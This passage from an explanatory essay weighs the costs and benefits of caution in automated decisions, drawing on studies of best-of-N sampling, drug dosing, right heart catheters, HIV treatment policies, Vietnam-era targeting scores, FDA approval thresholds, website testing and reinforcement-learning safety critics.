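A fallback can also limit how hard a program searches for a good answer. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question, and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. With N = 1, the user gets the model's ordinary answer. A larger N helps if the scores are reliable, but it also gives the scoring program more chances to pick a bad answer that it overrates. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the scores kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell.

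The method chooses N using records that contain one answer per question and whether it was right. It estimates the accuracy of best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, by giving more weight to answers that best-of-N would be likely to pick. If an answer scores higher than a fraction F of the model's other answers to the same question, and there are no ties, its weight is N × F^(N−1). With N = 4, a top answer counts four times and a median answer counts half. F is estimated by generating more answers from the model, so companies can use the method without access to the model's internals. Predicting whether each answer is right makes the estimate more precise, as in the doubly robust score.

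For each N, they then calculate

lower bound = estimated improvement over N = 1 − c × standard error,

where c is large enough for all the bounds to hold together with 95% probability. The safe rule picks the N with the highest lower bound if that bound is above zero, and otherwise keeps N = 1. With enough data, the rule finds the best N on the list, and its chance of choosing one that is worse than N = 1 is at most about 5%.

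Tests of the rule used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three language models and two scoring programs, OASST and Skywork. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to N = 1, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the share of 100 repetitions in which the chosen N was worse than N = 1.

| Language model | Scoring program | Always N = 256 | N with the highest estimate | Safe rule |
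|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Skywork | +23.7 (0%) | +22.9 (0%) | +20.6 (0%) |
| Llama | Skywork | +15.9 (0%) | +15.1 (0%) | +14.1 (0%) |
| Qwen | Skywork | +3.1 (0%) | +2.9 (0%) | +2.2 (0%) |
| Gemma | OASST | +4.2 (0%) | +4.5 (0%) | +4.0 (0%) |
| Llama | OASST | −0.5 (100%) | −0.1 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) |
| Qwen | OASST | −1.5 (100%) | −0.8 (73%) | −0.2 (14%) |

With Skywork, the safe rule did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse than picking the highest estimate. With Qwen and OASST, N = 1 was the best choice, and the safe rule cut the share of harmful choices from 73% to 14%.

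That is still well above 5%. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and at N = 256 almost all the weight falls on a few top answers, so the effective sample size of 3,973 records is only about 25. A version that used the weights without the predictions had wider margins of error. It made a harmful choice for Qwen with OASST only 1% of the time, but it improved Qwen with Skywork by 0.4 points instead of 2.2.

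### When the world changes

A penalty, constraint or fallback that works on past data may fail once actions start to have different effects. Richens and colleagues prove that any objective based only on the circumstances, the action and the actual result leads to needless harm after some change in those effects. Harm is needless here if another action would have been at least as good on average and less harmful.

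The theorem requires a default and at least two other actions. It also assumes that results matter enough that the best result of any of these actions is better than the worst result of any other. A patient who would rather die treated than recover untreated would violate this assumption, but few patients have that preference. The theorem covers a single decision by a single agent, with no hidden factor that influences both the action and the result.

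In a model of the drug aripiprazole based on randomized trials, higher doses lead to more varied results, so a program that penalizes variance picks a lower dose, which also does less harm. If conditions change so that untreated patients' results vary a great deal and higher doses make them more alike, the same penalty favours higher doses. The program then picks a dose that does less good on average, and more harm, than the dose with the highest average benefit.

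The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely or harmful it would be. The result is also weaker than it sounds for a program that maximizes the patient's own expected utility, because a less harmful alternative can at best tie with the action the program chooses. Such a program does needless harm only when it breaks a tie the wrong way, as when a doctor picks treatment 2 over treatment 1.

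When conditions change, the guarantee for the harm-penalized objective holds only if the program knows the new true causal model. If a hospital's patients changed from Population 1 to Population 2, a program that estimates harm from the cure rates and an assumed correlation would calculate the same harm rate as before. Subtracting harm from the reward therefore protects patients only from changes that are reflected in the data or the designer's assumptions.

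Moon measured a similar weakness in fallbacks. At t = 0.75, a threshold calibrated on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, released answers to 29% of the questions in another set, PopQA. The models would have scored better by answering none of the PopQA questions. A threshold calibrated on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA. A designer who relies on such a threshold needs new questions with known answers to recalibrate it whenever the kind of question changes.

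## What caution costs in missed improvements

Every penalty, constraint and fallback blocks some changes that would have helped. In some studies caution removed most of the harm while giving up a few percent of the benefit, and in others it kept a damaging policy largely in place. The figures come from old records, fitted models and simulations, and none of these studies put a cautious policy into use.

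### When the default is close to the best choice

Doctors diagnose some patients by passing a tube called a right heart catheter into the artery leading to the lungs. The diagnosis can lead to life-saving treatment, but the procedure can kill. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed the records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the catheter. They estimated that it raised 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Doctors chose who received it, so the estimate is right only if the records cover every relevant difference between the two groups.

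The researchers then had a program learn simple decision trees from ten clinical variables. They varied K from 0.5 to 2, so that a death caused by the catheter counted between half as much and twice as much as a death it would have prevented. The program used the worst-case rules described earlier because nobody can observe how many patients the catheter harms.

| Policy | Most patients it could harm | Most patients it could deny a useful catheter |
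|---|---|---|
| Catheter for almost everyone (low K) | 30% | almost none |
| Symmetric policy (K = 1) | 6% | just over 18% |
| Catheter for almost no one (high K) | almost none | 25% |

These percentages are upper limits, and the true values could be far lower. If the catheter saved nobody, for example, giving it to everyone would harm 4.5% of patients rather than 30%.

For any group of patients, the largest share the catheter could harm minus the largest share it could help equals its average effect on mortality, which we can estimate from the data. For all patients, the difference is 30 − 25 = 5 points, which matches the estimate of 4.5 after rounding. The symmetric policy could harm up to 6% of patients and help up to 25 − 18 = 7%, so it lowers mortality by roughly 1 point compared with never using the catheter.

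A hospital that moved from the symmetric policy to almost never using the catheter would therefore lose about one more patient in 100. If it instead used the catheter on almost everyone, it would lose five or six more in 100. Caution lost few additional patients because the default, no catheter, was already close to the best policy, but one in 100 is still about 57 of the people in these records.

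### When the benefit is flat near its peak

Richens and colleagues found a much better trade-off in their model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. Harm here means worse symptoms than without the drug. The dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg, and they report that a slightly lower dose can cut harm by 90% while reducing average improvement by only 2%. The table adds more doses, calculated from the model's published parameters.

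| Daily dose | Improvement lost | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | none | none |
| 18.4 mg | 0.2% | 50% |
| 17.3 mg | 0.9% | 78% |
| 16.3 mg | 2% | 90% |
| 10 mg | 22% | over 99.9% |

The first milligrams cut from the dose reduce the improvement so little because the curve of improvement against dose is flat at its peak. Near the peak, the loss grows with the square of the distance from it, so a 3 mg cut loses about nine times as much improvement as a 1 mg cut. Each milligram cut reduces harm by half or more. If the improvement rose in a straight line up to 19.3 mg, a 3 mg cut would lose about 16% of it.

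The trade-off also matters less than the percentages suggest. At the best dose, the average improvement is 10.4 points on a scale of psychotic symptoms, and the average harm is 0.005 points. Someone with K = 2 would lower the dose by less than 0.1 mg. Richens and colleagues reach 17.3 mg only by setting the extra weight on harm to 100. The model leaves out side effects, which could be a much better reason for a lower dose.

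A doctor choosing between whole drugs can't make such small adjustments. The HIV study in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* covered 60 months of synthetic patients' records, and each month the program picked one of four drug combinations. One combination served as the default for measuring harm. These are the results for an assumed correlation of 0.5 between a patient's outcomes on different drugs:

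| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Learned, β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.6% |
| Learned, β = 5 | 5.09 | 10.9% |
| Learned, β = 7 | 4.90 | 6.5% |
| Past treatment | 3.35 | 38.3% |

Across all the penalties and correlations the paper tried, the cautious policies had a harm rate 51–76% lower and an average outcome 6–19% lower than the policy that ignored harm. That policy improved the average outcome over past treatment by 2.72, and the cautious policies lost 13–43% of that improvement, though the paper describes the outcomes as comparable. The cautious policies still beat past treatment on both measures, so a clinic that would otherwise have changed nothing would gain from adopting any of them.

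The exact amount of improvement lost to caution is doubtful, though. With β = 3, the cautious policy scores 5.32 − 3 × 0.126 = 4.94 on the objective it was trained to maximize. The policy trained without the harm penalty scores higher, at 6.06 − 3 × 0.268 = 5.26. Either training failed to find the best policy or the evaluation's scores are inaccurate. The evaluation reweights each month's records separately, so it omits a new treatment's effect on a patient's health in later months. A better-trained cautious policy might have given up less improvement.

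### When the default does damage

During the Vietnam War, the US military gave each region a security score from 1 to 5, which Air Force commanders consulted when choosing targets, with 1 being the highest priority for air strikes. The Hamlet Evaluation System calculated the score by using fixed tables to combine 20 ratings, such as enemy activity and public health. Dell and Querubin later compared regions just above and below the cutoffs between scores and found that the air strikes had largely backfired by increasing insurgent activity.

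Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, asked whether data available at the time could have improved the tables. They used late 1969 scores for 1,954 regions and January 1970 survey results on safety, the economy and civic life.

One measure of a policy's caution is its average conditional risk, the share of the population in groups that do worse on average under the new policy than under the default. If there are two groups of equal size, a policy that raises one group's average outcome by 4 and lowers the other's by 2 has a risk of 50%, while a policy that raises both by 1 has a risk of zero. Both policies raise the overall average by 1. Unlike the harm rate, this risk depends only on group averages, so it can be estimated from ordinary data.

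The risk of switching everyone to the new drug depends on how finely we divide patients. Assuming the running trial's cure rates are exact, the risk is zero if the hospital counts all patients as one group, but 50% if it divides them by the blood test from the earlier example, because the half who test negative do worse on the new drug.

In practice the program has only estimates for each group, so Jia and colleagues use a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of a bad result. For every group whose decision would change, the program calculates the probability that the group would do worse, given the data. It then looks for the policy that maximizes

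expected outcome, subject to: average over the population of P(group does worse) ≤ ε.

Groups that keep the default count as zero. In the running trial, if we start with no prior opinion, the new drug has a 9% chance of being worse. A hospital that treats all patients alike could therefore switch if ε were 10% but not if it were 5%.

This constraint can rule out large improvements because it doesn't account for the size of gains and losses. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the estimated benefit is 10 for one group, with a standard deviation of 10, and 1 for another, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the groups are equally large, changing the policy for both raises the average by 5.5, with a risk of 8%. If the risk is limited to 5%, the program can change the policy only for the second group, and the average gain falls to 0.5.

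The next table shows how far the program changed the Vietnam scores when its aim was regional safety. It never changed a score by more than one point.

| Highest risk allowed | Regions scored 2 that rose to 3 | Regions scored 3 that rose to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 46.5% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 1.4% |

With the 1% limit, about 86% of the regions scored 2 kept a score that made air strikes more likely. The program lowered the score of 3.4% of the regions scored 3, partly because the tables could not give a worse score for a better rating.

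The program was cautious because the old system always gave two regions with the same ratings the same score, so there were no records of what a different score would have done in such a region. The program had to extrapolate from regions with other ratings. When a default never varies, there is little evidence about the alternatives, and a strict evidence requirement then makes the default hard to replace, however harmful it is. The study can't show how many people a better table would have spared, because nobody used the new scores and commanders might have responded to them differently.

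Drug approval raises the same problem when the default is a fatal disease with no good treatment. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what level of proof the US drug regulator should require for drugs treating 25 of the leading causes of death. They assumed that a drug either has a specified benefit or has no benefit and causes side effects. Using national data on the burden of each disease, they estimated the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a good one, including harm to patients in the trial as well as those treated later. They then found the trial size and approval threshold that minimized expected harm.

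| Disease | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| *Usual standard, any disease* | *2.5%* |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The running trial's result is equivalent to a level of about 9%, so it would pass at the levels for pancreatic cancer and cirrhosis and fail at the others, though each level is meant for a trial of the size calculated for that disease. By Tetenov's method, the level for pancreatic cancer corresponds to a K of about 5, compared with about 280 for the usual standard.

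The calculation supports a higher standard for prostate cancer as well as lower ones for deadlier diseases, so it isn't a general case against caution. It depends on the costs and on how likely a new drug is to work, and it doesn't count patients who died waiting for a drug. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the journal version, notes that the choice of control group, outcome and follow-up period also affects the balance between the two errors. A regulator could therefore become stricter or more lenient without changing the threshold.

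### When most changes are bad

Caution can also improve average results. Jia and colleagues simulated a treatment that helps a quarter of the population and hurts everyone else, with treating nobody as the default. A program learned whom to treat from data on 50 to 500 patients. A risk limit of about 5% gave better average outcomes than no limit, especially when the sample was small or the outcomes were noisy. Without a limit, the program treated some people because of chance results, and most of the people it could pick this way were people the treatment hurt.

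The same reasoning applies to companies that test many website changes before launching them. Suppose two online shops each test 1,000 changes and measure each one's effect on revenue with a standard error of 1 cent per visit. At both shops, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 cent. At the first, changes are as likely to help as to hurt. At the second, the average change loses 1 cent per visit. The table gives each shop's total gain in cents per visit, assuming the effects add up.

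| Launch if the estimate is above | Total gain, first shop | Total gain, second shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 282 | −20 |
| 1 cent | 220 | 25 |
| 1.96 cents | 108 | 13 |

The first shop gives up more than 60% of its possible gain if it waits for the usual significance cutoff of 1.96. The second shop loses money if it launches every change with a positive estimate, and it does best with a cutoff of 1 cent. Both shops' best cutoffs give losses and gains equal weight. The second shop is stricter only because it knows that most of its ideas fail, which it can learn from its earlier tests. A hospital with one new drug has to rely on the record of similar drugs. The shop can also undo most bad launches within a day, so it has less reason for caution than a surgeon.

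### When the program is cautious in the wrong places

How much improvement a program misses by being cautious also depends on how well it can tell dangerous actions from safe ones. In reinforcement learning, a safety critic is the part of a program that predicts how much damage, such as collisions, will follow from an action. A conservative critic is designed to overestimate damage so that it rarely underestimates it. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that this can make all actions look about equally dangerous, leaving the program unable to tell which are safer.

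Their critic raises its damage predictions mainly where they are uncertain, and doubles the increase where the predicted damage is above average. They tested it on six simulated tasks. The table shows average reward, then average damage, for three of them. In the first two, a car has to press buttons and avoid hazards, and in the third, a robot has to run without breaking a speed limit.

| Task | No critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-based critic |
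|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, fewer hazards | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Buttons, more hazards | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Running robot | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

In both button tasks, the new critic reduced damage by nearly 40% compared with no critic, and the car earned slightly more reward. A car can drive around a hazard and still reach the button. The running robot is rewarded for running, which the speed limit directly restricts. In that task, the new critic reduced damage by 99%, but the robot lost a third of its reward.

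The results are weaker evidence against conservative critics in general. Bethell and colleagues write that such critics often penalize actions too heavily, but in four of the six tasks the program earned more reward with the conservative critic than with the plain one. With the plain critic, it gave up two thirds of the reward in the harder button task. Results also varied a great deal between episodes. The new critic's clearer advantage is in its predictions. On a driving task, the researchers compared how sharply predicted and actual damage rose near hazards. The error was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the plain one and 0.10 for the new one.

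### Choosing the weight

A designer still has to decide how much caution to build in. They can ask people what they value, or estimate it from data as Montazerhodjat and Lo do. Others can then see the reasons for the choice and challenge them. But people disagree, sometimes because they stand to lose different things. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's example, patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about a drug's side effects than a company does if its shareholders would pay for the lawsuits. A regulator that asks both still has to choose between their answers.

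Another way to find the weight is to infer it from a threshold already in use. Montazerhodjat and Lo run their calculation backwards to find the harms that would justify the regulator's usual standard. This is a good test of consistency, since using one threshold for every disease makes sense only if the balance of harms is similar for all of them. But it is a poor way to learn what anyone values, because the customary thresholds, they say, came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, so a weight inferred from them may reflect only habit.

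Ben-Michael and colleagues note that, instead of capping harm, a hospital could limit the share of patients who miss a useful treatment and then minimize harm. Either cap is hard to set when only the worst case is known. For the catheter, a 10% cap on possible harm would allow the symmetric policy but a 5% cap would rule it out, even though the policy's true harm rate might be well below 5%.

A trade-off curve is usually the best place to start, because it shows how much improvement each further step of caution gives up. Someone who sees the aripiprazole curve doesn't need an exact K to prefer 18.4 mg to 10 mg. The curve should show absolute amounts, since "90% less harm" can mean 0.005 points on a symptom scale, and margins of error, which the HIV results lack. If the harm rate depends on an untestable assumption, the designer can draw a curve for each plausible assumption, or plot average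 conditional risk instead.

People still have to choose a point on the curve, and once they see it they may choose the one that gives them the policy they already wanted. A hospital can guard against this by agreeing, before anyone sees the curve, on the most benefit it would give up to avoid a given amount of harm. It should then measure the lost benefit and the avoided harm on patients whose records weren't used to train the program.
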